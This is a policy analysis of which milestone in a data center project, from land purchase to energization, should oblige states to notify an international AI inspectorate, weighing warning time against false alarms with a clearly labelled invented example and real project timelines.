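# Which project milestone should make an AI data center notifiable

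## What advance notice is for and how a data center project unfolds

An AI data center is a building or campus filled with the specialized chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The chips are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling, and only a handful of firms design and make the best ones. For these reasons, several proposals for international agreements on AI start with the hardware. Under these proposals, each state would tell an international body where its large collections of chips are, and inspectors would check in person.

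A state can make such a report about a facility that is already running or one that is still planned. An agreement that covers planned facilities must name the event in a project that starts the duty to report. That event is the trigger, the report is a notification, and the body that receives and checks notifications is the inspectorate. The candidate triggers are land purchase, permit filing, the final investment decision, equipment orders, groundbreaking and energization. How large a facility must be before the duty applies is a separate question, and a comparison of triggers can assume it has been settled.

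### Why ask for notice before a facility runs

An inspectorate that first hears of a large data center when it opens has hardly any time to act before the chips could complete a prohibited training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure a run's size. By the paper's calculation, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at half their peak speed, would need about two years to reach that limit. At the same speed per chip, a hall of 100,000 H100s would need a little under three hours. Real runs would lose some efficiency at that scale, but even at a tenth of the assumed speed the hall would cross the limit in about 28 hours.

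Inspection also takes preparation. Under the draft, states accept continuous monitoring at every declared site, and the possible means include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the equipment in more detail: taps that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that record power use, tamper-proof server enclosures, and small trusted clusters that analyze what the other devices collect. Somebody has to build this equipment, and both sides have to vet it. Owners could retrofit some versions onto chips they already have, so late notice would not rule out monitoring. Still, installing the devices during construction is presumably cheaper than interrupting a data hall that is already earning money.

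Developers need to account for some requirements long before a data center opens. Scher and colleagues suggest that an inspection team should be able to reach any monitored cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. They also ask states to avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers in one facility, because this might make it harder to verify what the chips are doing. The choice of site determines the travel time, and the floor plan determines much of the mixing. An architect can respond to an early objection by revising the drawings, but fixing the same problem after opening may require rebuilding. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that nuclear inspectors check building designs both during and after construction for much the same reason.

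A notification gives the inspectorate something to ask about, even if it is false. Baker observes that a state required to report details must tell detailed lies if it wants to hide something, and detailed lies are easier to catch. One of his cases is Syria, which bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities, noted the mismatch in a report concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Data center notifications would allow similar checks, such as comparing the stated power demand with the transformers on order.

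Resolving questions takes time, however. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses that starts with requests for clarification, moves to focused investigations and more intrusive checks, and ends with temporary pauses and partial penalties. Before a facility runs, the inspectorate can use the milder responses without worrying about what the chips are doing in the meantime.

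The remaining purpose of advance notice is to help inspectors act against sites that nobody reports. Without a duty to notify, a satellite photograph of a half-built hall with heavy cooling equipment proves little, since the owner can say that the declaration will follow when the chips arrive. If notice is required, failing to give it is itself a breach, and the inspectorate can act without showing what the owner meant to compute. Similarly, Baker and colleagues write that an agreement can define a state's refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a procedural violation and presume that it hides a substantive one.

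How useful advance notice is depends on the data center's size. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip) are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The older IAEA system for nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and, by Baker's account, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Notifications from honest builders shorten the list of construction sites that an analyst has to explain, but they don't identify the dishonest builders.

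### From site search to running chips

A large project usually begins with a search for electricity. The developer, which may be a technology company or a firm that builds for tenants, looks for places where a utility can supply enough power soon enough, with network cables nearby, some means of cooling, and a local government willing to host the project. Developers often approach landowners through subsidiaries with uninformative names, because sellers ask for a higher price when they know who the buyer is. The developer may take out option contracts on several sites at once, paying for the right to buy the land later, and may let some or all of them lapse. It asks the utility what a connection would involve and rules out many sites based on the answer.

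*Land purchase* occurs when the developer takes title to the site or signs a long lease on it. An option contract is not a purchase, though it can keep the land off the market while the developer decides.

*Permit filing* means applying for permission to build or operate, such as through a rezoning request, a building permit application or an air permit application for backup generators. A developer makes many filings with different offices for one project, so a notification rule has to specify which one counts. While the offices review the applications, engineers finish the design and the finance department looks for lenders and, if the developer builds for others, a tenant.

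The *final investment decision* (FID) is the company's decision to commit the funds to build the project. Typically, a board or investment committee makes it by vote, and the record stays inside the company.

For the purpose of a trigger, an *equipment order* is a binding contract for long-lead equipment, such as transformers, turbines and chillers, that the developer must order long before it can install them. The AI chips usually come under a separate contract, which is often signed later and sometimes by a different buyer.

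*Groundbreaking* is the start of physical work on the site. Its date depends on the legal definition, because clearing trees, grading soil and pouring foundations can happen months apart. Crews then build the shell, a substation, the electrical rooms and the cooling plant.

*Energization* is the first supply of operating power to the facility or to part of it. On a campus this tends to happen one hall at a time, so one hall may be computing while the next is still under construction. The chips in an energized hall start later, because technicians first test the power and cooling, often with heaters that imitate the load of servers, before they install the racks, connect the network and hand the machines to their users.

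Real projects depart from this sequence. When transformers are scarce, a developer may order them before its board has formally committed the money, and resell the order if the project is cancelled. A cautious buyer makes the land purchase conditional on rezoning, and so files for the permit before completing the purchase. Some crews grade the site under an early permit while officials are still reviewing the building plans. A company that converts a warehouse it already owns has no land to buy and may have no ground to break. Some developers build a shell before any tenant has signed, so nobody knows at groundbreaking whether the halls will ever hold AI chips. An inspectorate therefore cannot infer from one milestone that a project has passed the others on the list.

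### What AI proposals ask states to declare

Five of the main proposals have extensive provisions on declaring hardware, but none of these provisions specifies when a planned facility becomes declarable.

This is mostly because they attach the duty to chips. Under the treaty drafted in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), states report the amount and locations of "large concentrations of advanced hardware". A building site contains no such hardware, so on a literal reading the duty begins when the chips arrive. Miotti also says that the reporting procedure must allow for the detection of secret facilities, which is an argument for starting earlier, but gives no date. Baker and colleagues want organizations to declare their ownership and use of large clusters, meaning thousands of high-end chips, but a company that has only laid a foundation and ordered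 chips does not yet own a cluster.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) would have countries report the locations of data centers that house AI chips, count the chips and keep an updated registry. It emphasizes chips because secret data centers may be hard to detect, and because advances in distributed training will let several distant sites work as one, which makes the single building a poor unit of control. It adds that chips are closer to the activity that an agreement regulates, and that the cutting-edge ones come from fewer than 20 factories.

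If the inspectorate could follow every chip from the factory, an empty hall would threaten nobody, which is a serious objection to requiring notice of buildings. But following every chip would be hard. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of relevant chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. They recommend monitoring both chips and data centers in practice, and say a search for buildings may be effective for sites of more than 50,000 chips. A chip registry also doesn't help with tasks that need advance notice, such as a design check.

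In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want to detect the construction of unauthorized data centers as well as their operation, early enough that the violator has gained no meaningful advantage. However, their inspections take place at sites that a state has already declared, and they do not say when it must declare them. This leaves a gap, because an analyst who sees a new foundation can call it unauthorized only by comparing it with a list of authorized sites. Somebody therefore has to notify the inspectorate of each authorized site by groundbreaking at the latest.

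The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues is the most exact about dates. It requires any set of networked or co-located chips above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a declared facility. States must submit a register of these clusters within 120 days after the agreement takes effect and update it at least every 90 days. They must also give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, which may not proceed until the inspectorate approves it.

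These rules imply a trigger for notification. A new hall cannot lawfully receive a large cluster until it is a declared facility, and chips cannot lawfully be shipped to it without two weeks' notice. A state could therefore say nothing about a project during years of planning and construction and declare it only two weeks before the chips ship, when the building is up and probably has power, without breaking any of these rules.

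The same draft does require advance notice for some training runs. States must report those above 10²² FLOP before they begin, together with the code and data, and inspectors must approve them in writing. The commentary also cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties agreed to notify each other when they replaced capital ships. The omission probably arose because Scher and colleagues were thinking first of existing chips, which they regard as the harder part of the problem.

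### Four tests for a trigger

Lead time is the time between a milestone and when the facility first operates. It limits what the inspectorate can do with a notification. A few weeks may be enough to send a team, but not to change the building's layout.

A milestone's completion rate is the share of projects reaching it that later operate as notifiable facilities. Notifications about the other projects are false alarms, and each one takes staff time.

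Provability is how well an outsider can show that a project passed a milestone, and when, if nobody reported it. An excavation is more provable than a board vote because a satellite can photograph it.

The last test is burden, which covers the cost of preparing notifications and the exposure of commercial secrets. Baker lists the protection of state and commercial secrets among the recurring pressures in nuclear negotiations, along with limits on cost and disruption. Baker and colleagues are not very worried about declarations of ownership, because these reveal much less than declarations of use, which would contain model weights and algorithms. An adversary might use the declared locations for military targeting, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This reasoning applies to existing clusters,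 whereas a notification about a planned site also reveals where a company is buying land and how much computing power it expects to have in two or three years. Landowners and rivals would both pay for that information, so the burden is likely to be heaviest for the earliest triggers. The inspectorate could reduce it by keeping notifications confidential, if companies trusted it to do so.

Some laws already require notice of data centers, but most of them serve residents, electricity grids or water planning. Residents want to hear of a project while they can still oppose it, and a grid operator wants to know what load to expect. Neither usually has to deal with a government that is hiding the project, and a developer who needs a permit or a power connection has its own reasons to come forward. A trigger that works in these laws may therefore not suit a treaty, but the laws can still show which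 wording is effective, how companies postpone the notification date, and how many notified projects never go ahead.

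## How earlier warning trades against false alarms and concealment

An early trigger gives the inspectorate more time to act, but also more notifications about projects that will never run. How much more of each depends on the lead time and the completion rate, which the inspectorate can estimate from good records of past projects. A trigger with a long lead time and a high completion rate can still fail if the inspectorate cannot prove that a project has reached it.

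### The arithmetic of a trigger

Suppose that N projects reach a milestone with completion rate *p*. If every developer reports, the inspectorate receives N notifications. Of these, *p*N concern real facilities and (1 − *p*)N are false alarms. Dividing the second number by the first gives the false alarms per real facility:

*F* = (1 − *p*) / *p*

The ratio of false alarms to real facilities rises steeply as the completion rate *p* falls. At a completion rate of 90%, there is one false alarm for every nine real facilities. At 50% there is one for each real facility, and at 20% there are four for each. A company that buys five sites to build on the best one has a completion rate of 20% for land purchase, even if it never cancels a facility.

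Usable warning is the lead time *L* minus the time *T* that the inspectorate needs to prepare:

*W* = *L* − *T*

If *W* is negative, the facility starts running before the inspectors are ready. *T* includes the time needed to examine the drawings, agree on access and build the monitoring equipment, so a larger staff or a stock of standard devices would shorten it.

Both formulas assume that the notification arrives. Suppose a company takes its final investment decision (FID) and tells nobody. An inspector cannot see the board minutes, so the company can claim that the board has not voted yet. The trigger then gives no warning, however long the lead time. If nobody can prove a breach, the duty binds only honest builders. Estimates of *p* and *L* will not show this problem, because researchers would base them on projects that people know about. An earlier milestone can also be easier to prove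 than a later one. For example, a permit application in a public file is easier to prove than a board vote that may come months later.

How soon outsiders can show a breach also matters. If they discover an unreported project five months after the milestone, the inspectorate has lost five months of warning.

### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Of 100 projects that acquire land, 60 file for permits, 45 order long-lead equipment, 40 reach a final investment decision, 38 break ground and 36 begin operating. The inspectorate needs 12 months to prepare.

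| Trigger | Notifications | Completion rate | False alarms | False alarms per real facility | Lead time (months) | Usable warning (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | 100 | 36% | 64 | 1.78 | 36 | 24 |
| Permit filing | 60 | 60% | 24 | 0.67 | 27 | 15 |
| Equipment order | 45 | 80% | 9 | 0.25 | 24 | 12 |
| FID | 40 | 90% | 4 | 0.11 | 18 | 6 |
| Groundbreaking | 38 | 95% | 2 | 0.06 | 15 | 3 |
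| Energization | 36 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −12 |

Moving the trigger from permit filing to equipment orders removes 15 false alarms but shortens the warning by three months. Moving it again, to the final investment decision, removes only five more and shortens the warning by another six months.

To choose between triggers, the inspectorate has to express false alarms and warning in the same unit. Let *c* be the number of months of usable warning on one real facility that the inspectorate would give up to avoid one false alarm. This number takes into account staff time and the burden on the company that reported. Each trigger's score is *W* − *cF*, with *W* counted as zero when it is negative.

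With 12 months of preparation, land purchase scores best when *c* is below about 7.9, equipment orders when it is between 7.9 and about 43, and FID when it is between 43 and 54. Above 54, no advance notice is worth its false alarms. Permit filing never scores best. Equipment orders give almost as much warning with far fewer false alarms, and whenever *c* is low enough for permit filing to beat equipment orders, it is also low enough for land purchase to beat both.

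The next table varies the preparation time as well. "None" means that every early trigger scores below zero.

| Preparation time | *c* = 5 | *c* = 20 | *c* = 50 | *c* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Land purchase | Equipment order | FID | Groundbreaking |
| 12 months | Land purchase | Equipment order | FID | None |
| 18 months | Land purchase | Equipment order | None | None |
| 24 months | Land purchase | None | None | None |

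A longer preparation time shortens the warning from every trigger that still gives usable warning by the same number of months, so it doesn't change their order. As preparation time grows, the later triggers stop giving usable warning one at a time.

The score counts each month of warning equally, which is doubtful. An inspectorate that is ready after 12 months may have little use for another 24. If spare months were worth nothing, it should choose the latest milestone that still leaves time to prepare. That milestone would be groundbreaking if preparation takes up to 15 months, FID up to 18, equipment orders up to 24, permit filing up to 27 and land purchase up to 36. An inspectorate that needs 12 months would therefore choose groundbreaking and accept two false alarms, whereas using the score with a low *c* it would choose land purchase and accept 64. The best choice is probably between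 these, because an inspectorate can use spare months to object to a floor plan or follow up a suspicious answer, but the first few are likely to matter most.

Suppose that two of the 36 facilities belong to owners who report only when outsiders could prove a breach, and that outsiders can prove a groundbreaking but not a land purchase. A land-purchase trigger then gives 24 months' warning on 34 facilities and none on the other two, while a groundbreaking trigger gives three months on all 36. The land-purchase trigger looks far better in total, with 816 facility-months of warning against 108, but it gives no warning of the two facilities that are most important to find. Average warning is therefore a poor guide when a few builders pose most of the danger, and treaty designers should calculate usable warning separately for builders who would rather not report.

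### How long real projects take

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, compiles a public database of large AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. The dates in the next table come from five of its site records: *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Meta Hyperion*. Land clearing is the first physical work that Epoch records at each site. The last column again assumes 12 months of preparation.

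| Site | Land clearing begins | First operation | Months between | Usable warning (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 28 February 2025 | 19 October 2025 | 8 | −4 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 31 May 2024 | 26 September 2025 | 16 | 4 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 9 February 2024 | 23 June 2025 | 16 | 4 |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | 14 July 2023 | 16 April 2026 | 33 | 21 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 20 December 2024 | 1 January 2028 (projected) | 36 | 24 |

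The invented lead time of 15 months from groundbreaking is close to the lead times of two of these projects, but the slowest project takes more than four times as long as the fastest. Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had a head start because crews cleared land next to an existing building. xAI also got power quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi.

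Its predecessor, Colossus 1, was built even faster. Fortune (2024) reported in early September that Musk claimed his team had brought its 100,000 H100 chips online in 122 days "from start to finish", and that xAI had selected the site only in June. If both statements are right, the 122 days began before xAI had chosen a site, and even a trigger at site selection would have given about three months' notice at most. xAI converted an existing factory building, which avoided most of the construction that would have given inspectors time. A builder who is racing a rival, or who hopes to finish a training run before anyone can object, is likely to look for the same shortcuts. The fast cases therefore deserve more weight than the average when the parties decide how long the inspectorate may take to prepare.

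"First operation" refers only to the first part of a campus. Abilene started with one building holding the equivalent of about 127,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects the last two of its eight buildings to start around 1 November 2026, bringing the total to about a million. Measured to that date, the lead time is 29 months instead of 16. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power capacity. But the warning that matters is the time before the first hall starts operating, because Abilene's first building alone is larger than the 100,000-chip hall that, by the earlier calculation, could cross the draft treaty's training limit within hours.

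These dates are approximate. Epoch AI usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, and waits longer if the images show no cooling or power equipment by then. It based the June 2025 date for New Carlisle on when the roofs were finished, although Amazon's cloud chief confirmed in October that about 500,000 chips were running there. The project's start date is also uncertain. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), construction began in September 2024, seven months after the land clearing that Epoch observed. The lead time to Epoch's date of first operation is 16 months from land clearing but about nine from the start of construction, so an inspectorate that needs a year has enough time only if land clearing counts as groundbreaking.

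Much less data is available on the earlier milestones. The Epoch AI database has no field for the date of land purchase, FID or equipment orders. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) write that a project can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. That figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells forecasts of data center capacity. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* (2026) puts the usual time from securing permits to energizing a large data center at more than a year. Developers may file for permits well before they secure them or, in some cases, after work has begun. At New Carlisle, the outline of the site for buildings 19 to 32 was visible from above in February 2026, and Amazon filed for the air permit in May.

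Energization can also come months before or after a data center starts running. Epoch AI expects Hyperion's new grid power stations to enter service in December 2026, 13 months before the first phase runs. At Colossus 1, according to Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), xAI powered the first chips with temporary turbines before it connected the new substation, which was delivering grid power by May 2025. A notice triggered by the grid connection would have come about eight months after Colossus 1 started running.

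An inspectorate would also have to plan around the opening dates in the notifications, which are forecasts by people with reasons to be optimistic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with satellite images of Colossus and of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and concludes that nobody should rely on company timelines or permits alone. In New Mexico, the public schedule for a campus that STACK Infrastructure is building for Oracle had construction starting in late 2025 and operations starting a year later. After trouble with air permits and a gas pipeline, Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected completion of the whole campus in late 2028. Such delays do little harm to an inspectorate because they give it more time.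 Projects that open early are the greater concern, and Colossus suggests that builders with existing buildings and their own power are the most likely to do so.

### How many projects fail, and when

No public count of troubled projects gives a completion rate. To measure one, a researcher would have to list every project that reached a milestone in a given year and follow each until it started operating or was canceled. Most published figures either count cancellations without giving the total number of projects at that stage, or combine cancellations with delays, even though a delayed project is not a false alarm if it eventually operates.

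The counts show that cancellations are rising. Citing the publication Heatmap, Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) reports that local opposition ended two US projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The research firm 10a Labs counted more in 2025, with 31 cancellations and another 17 delays, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026 alone, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed. It doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones, so anywhere from a handful to nearly all of the 75 could be false alarms.

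Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, starts from projects with an announced opening date, which provides a total to measure delays against. It found that 26% of 110 projects due in 2025 were late. Latitude Media reported that the firm counted 140 projects for 2026, with 16 gigawatts of planned capacity, and that only five gigawatts of that capacity were under construction. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) summarizes the firm's forecast that about a third of the data centers due in 2026 will open late or may never open. Yet *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that the firm's database held only nine cancelled projects in February.

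Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute Sightline's total. They say that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than five gigawatts under construction, and that Sightline follows mainly large public announcements, many of them by inexperienced developers. Their forecast of the capacity that the big cloud companies will build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months. SemiAnalysis sells a competing data set and outsiders cannot check most of it, so its numbers need some caution. Still, the dispute is partly about which projects to count, because counting press releases gives a much lower completion rate than counting buildings with equipment on order.

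The same article is the most useful source on when projects fail. It reports that most cancellations happen before a project has permits, a committed tenant, a grid connection or any construction, and that the cancelled projects had generally ordered no equipment. Its authors think a project becomes much less likely to be cancelled once it has at least two of three things: secured land, a defined source of power and approved permits. This is consistent with the invented example, in which most projects that fail do so between land purchase and equipment orders, but it doesn't confirm the example's percentages.

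Individual cases suggest what false alarms would look like. In April 2025 Microsoft halted early-stage projects on land it owned in Licking County, Ohio, and set aside two of the three sites for farming, Fortune (2025) reported. A land trigger would already have produced notifications for all three. Developers also abandon projects at the permit stage. Knuhtsen and colleagues say developers increasingly withdraw a proposal before a vote, then refile a changed design or move to a friendlier county. One planned facility can then produce two or three notifications in different places, and all but the last are false alarms.

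Groundbreaking does not guarantee completion either. Workers began clearing land at the developer Fermi's Texas site in October 2025, and in February the company announced that it had its air permit. Satellite images suggest little construction since, according to Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026), although Fermi says it paused because it had finished its first phase so quickly. WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on parts of Mount Pleasant site again* reports that Microsoft paused preliminary work on part of the Fairwater site, restarted it and paused it again. The first phase went ahead. OpenAI abandoned an expansion at Abilene, but Microsoft then took on the adjacent site with the same developer. That was not a false alarm by the definition used here, since a large data center is still due to be built there, but a notification naming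 OpenAI as the user would have been wrong.

The largest gap in this evidence is projects that nobody heard about. If a developer buys farmland through a subsidiary, fails to get power and sells the land, there is no cancellation for journalists to count. Opposition trackers miss the project because nobody opposed it. Epoch's database misses it too because, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it includes planned sites only after construction has started and only if Epoch thinks they have a significant chance of completion. A completion rate based on public projects would therefore overstate how often land purchases lead to finished data centers, perhaps by a lot. The database is also unsuitable for estimating how many projects fail after groundbreaking, because it leaves out the likely failures.

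The data are also geographically biased, because most of Epoch's sites are in the United States. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A national government that builds its own data centers would not face a hostile county board or need to compete for tenants, so it might complete nearly everything it starts. An early trigger would then produce few false alarms, but the government could also keep the early milestones out of public records.

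### Are false alarms cheap?

One objection to this arithmetic is that a false alarm is almost no burden. The developer fills in a form, then withdraws the notice when the project is canceled. The inspectorate need not send anyone until construction starts, so each withdrawn notice takes perhaps a few hours of a clerk's time. On this view, *c* is far below 7.9 months, and land purchase wins by a wide margin in the invented example.

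That argument depends on prompt withdrawals, but a developer has little reason to declare a project dead. Land keeps its value, and a site without power today may get it in three years. The number of notices on the register equals the number arriving each year times the average number of years they stay. Suppose the 100 hypothetical land purchases happen every year. The 36 real projects stay on the register for three years until they start running, so it holds 108 live notices at any time. If developers withdraw the other 64 after one year, the register holds 172 notices, and 63% of them are live. If the dead notices stay for five years, it holds 428, and a quarter are live.

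If inspectors learn that most land notices on such a register come to nothing, they will sensibly put off the expensive parts of their preparation until they see construction. In the example, they would then start at groundbreaking, with 15 months left and 12 months of work to do. The land trigger's usable warning would shrink from a nominal 24 months to three. A groundbreaking trigger gives the same three months with 62 fewer false alarms. Early notice keeps its value only for tasks small enough to do on every project, such as reading a site plan.

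A builder can also hide a project among cancelled ones by notifying it, announcing its cancellation and continuing to build. Suppose that one withdrawn notice in the example is a sham of this kind and that the inspectorate can visit eight cancelled sites, chosen at random. With a land trigger, there are 64 withdrawn notices, so the inspectorate has a one-in-eight chance of visiting the sham site. The chance rises to one in three with permit filing and eight in nine with equipment orders. With FID, there are only four withdrawn notices, so the inspectorate can visit every site.

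How much these odds matter depends on what a cancelled site looks like. If the developer only bought a field, a recent satellite image is enough to confirm the cancellation, and the inspectorate can check 64 fields without sending anyone. Most projects cancelled between land purchase and permit filing are probably of this kind, so the objection is largely right for them. It is much easier to hide a project in a warehouse that the developer still owns, or on a site with a finished shell and an air permit, because work could resume indoors. The inspectorate should treat a withdrawn notice for such a site as an open case until an inspector has been inside.

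## Land purchase and permit filing

In the invented example, a land-purchase trigger gave the inspectorate nine months more usable warning than a permit-filing trigger, and 40 more false alarms. Those numbers depend on everyone being able to agree on the day a developer acquires land or files for a permit. In practice, each milestone covers several events that may be months apart, and a developer who wants to notify late will choose the last one.

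### When a developer has acquired a site

A land trigger could start the duty to notify on the day a developer, or anyone acting for it, obtains the right to build a notifiable facility on a particular site. This wording would apply differently to outright purchases, long leases and option contracts.

In an outright land purchase, the parties usually sign a contract first and transfer the title later, and the contract may let the buyer withdraw in the meantime. The transfer is the better trigger because many countries record it in a public register. However, a buyer can also acquire the company that owns the land, in which case the registered owner stays the same. The trigger has to cover that kind of deal too.

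A developer with a long lease controls the site without owning it. The rule needs a minimum lease term so that renting a field to store building materials doesn't count. Leases are also harder to find than sales because some countries register only the longer ones.

An option contract gives the developer neither title nor possession, so the rule has to state whether it counts as an acquisition.

### Three cases that test the land trigger

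If an option to buy land counts as a purchase, a developer that holds options on five sites but intends to build on one will submit four notifications for sites it never builds on. If it doesn't count, the developer can keep an option open while it applies for permits and buy the land only when it is ready to build. A project in Imperial County, California, shows that permits can come before ownership. The county approved a merger of five parcels for the project. According to *Real Parties in Interest’s Objections to Tentative Decision* (2026), a court filing by the developer, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, one condition was that the parcels be under common ownership before the merger was recorded. A developer could therefore get that approval before it finished buying the land.

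The trigger should probably leave out options, and a permit trigger can catch a developer who delays the purchase. As a compromise, the developer could file a single notification that lists every optioned site and remove sites as options lapse. But developers want to hide that list from landowners, and the inspectorate could rarely show that a site was missing, because the parties to an option can often keep it out of the public register.

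A company may buy land years before deciding how to use it. A trigger for land bought "for a data center" wouldn't cover this purchase, because the buyer doesn't yet have that purpose. A trigger for all large land purchases would cover it, but would also cover many farms and housing estates. The duty to notify could instead start when the buyer settles on a use, but the company decides this internally, and outsiders cannot tell when.

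Even a buyer with a definite plan may purchase land that looks unrelated to computing. According to Pleasanton Weekly, the Imperial County developer said in a lawsuit that his company had bought 160 acres of farmland next to the site because the land came with a right to water. He proposed to leave the fields fallow and send the water to the data center. The farm is about twice the size of the building site, but someone who found the deed would have had no reason to connect the purchase with AI.

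A land trigger is even harder to apply to a site bought as a warehouse park. The buyer may really intend to build warehouses and only later lease one to an AI company. The old factory in Memphis that became Colossus 1 was presumably also bought before anyone planned a data center there. Another buyer may have planned a data center from the start and called it a warehouse to keep the price down. The land register would contain the same entry in both cases. A rule could start the duty to notify when the owner agrees to convert a building, but that would no longer be a land trigger.

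A land record proves that a parcel changed hands, between whom and when, but not why. In Imperial County, the purpose appeared in a planning document. *Lot Merger #00191 and vacation of Leimgruber Road* (2026), an entry in California's database of environmental notices, CEQAnet, describes a site of about 75 acres for a "Data Center Complex" with a substation, batteries and gas generators. An analyst can still use land records as leads, for example by looking for new companies that buy adjoining fields beside a transmission line. But a company accused on that basis could answer that it is buying farmland, and sometimes that would be true.

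### Which filing counts

A permit trigger starts the duty to notify on the day the developer, or anyone acting for it, submits an application for an authorization that the facility needs. The rule should refer to submission because officials may take months to accept an application as complete, or may refuse to receive it. In June 2026 Imperial County suspended approvals of data centers. It repealed the suspension on 6 October under a court order, and El Imparcial's *Tribunal ordena al Condado Imperial retirar moratoria para centros de datos* (2026) explains that officials may no longer cite it to turn applications away. If the trigger depended on acceptance, such a suspension could delay notification while the developer kept ordering equipment.

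At least four types of application could count.

A *zoning application* is a request to use land in a way that current rules prohibit or restrict. It comes early and discloses the intended use, but a developer who chooses land already zoned for data centers doesn't need one.

A *site plan application* contains drawings of the buildings, roads and substation, so it is the most useful for a design check. Developers often show officials a rough version first. According to the City of Imperial's *Data Center Project Timeline*, the developer met city staff in December 2024 and submitted an initial site plan, sketches and videos for preliminary comments the next month. A treaty would have to settle whether such an early submission counts as filing. The parties lose several months of warning if it doesn't, but developers may stop asking for early advice if it does.

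An *environmental application* may be a study of the whole project's effects or a request for a specific permit, such as an air permit for backup generators. These documents contain engineering figures that an inspectorate could compare with a notification, but the figures change. The Imperial County developer says his project went from 132 gas generators to 20. In a joint brief, his opponents Sierra Club and City of Imperial (2026) reply that no credible evidence supports the reduction. An air permit application can also come too late, as Amazon's did for the newer buildings at New Carlisle.

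In a *grid connection application*, a developer asks a utility to supply a certain amount of power. The application may contain the best early estimate of a facility's size, but many are exploratory. The public broadcaster KPBS reports in *The plan to build a massive data center in Imperial County* (2026) that the local utility had produced three feasibility studies for the same developer, covering data centers of various sizes. Some utilities are private companies with no duty to publish what customers request, and a developer with its own turbines can delay applying.

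The simplest rule would start the duty to notify when the developer submits the first of these, excluding grid inquiries made only to check whether power is available.

The main advantage of using any permit filing as the trigger is that a public body then holds a dated document signed by the developer. The developer cannot later claim that it had no plans for the site, and an inspectorate that suspects an unreported project can ask the permit office for the file.

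The disadvantage is that local law decides whether the document exists. The rules vary even within California. Hayward has required a major conditional use permit and a public hearing for every new data center since April 2026, and the City of Hayward's *Data Center Development Applications* adds that property owners within 300 feet of the site get a letter when an application arrives. In Gilroy, data centers are a permitted use in the general industrial zone and need only a design permit that city staff can issue. Imperial County also permits them by right in two industrial zones.

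### California's two-stage reporting law

California's AB 1577 requires data centers with an electrical capacity of at least 10 megawatts to file a report with the permit application, another at energization, and regular updates afterwards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 21 September 2026, and it should take effect at the start of 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026) reproduces the enacted text.

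| When | Who receives it | What the owner or operator must report |
|---|---|---|
| On applying for a discretionary permit, entitlement or land use authorization | The city or county | Estimates of annual energy consumption; annual onsite generation by type, including backup; average and maximum sound at the loudest point of the boundary |
| On energization, and after any substantive change | The California Energy Commission | Name, addresses and operator's contact details; month and year operation began; total floor area and the part used for computing; expected peak capacity, as stated in the grid connection request; expected onsite generation by type |
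| At least once a year after energization | The California Energy Commission | Maximum load, installed computing capacity, energy consumption, efficiency, onsite generation and fuel use, generally month by month; also refrigerants, cooling needs, energy storage and participation in schemes to cut demand at busy times |

The estimates in the application must be the best available when the developer submits it. The Energy Commission will set the form and timing of its own reports, so "upon energization" doesn't yet mean a specific number of days. The act itself contains no penalty for a missing or late report.

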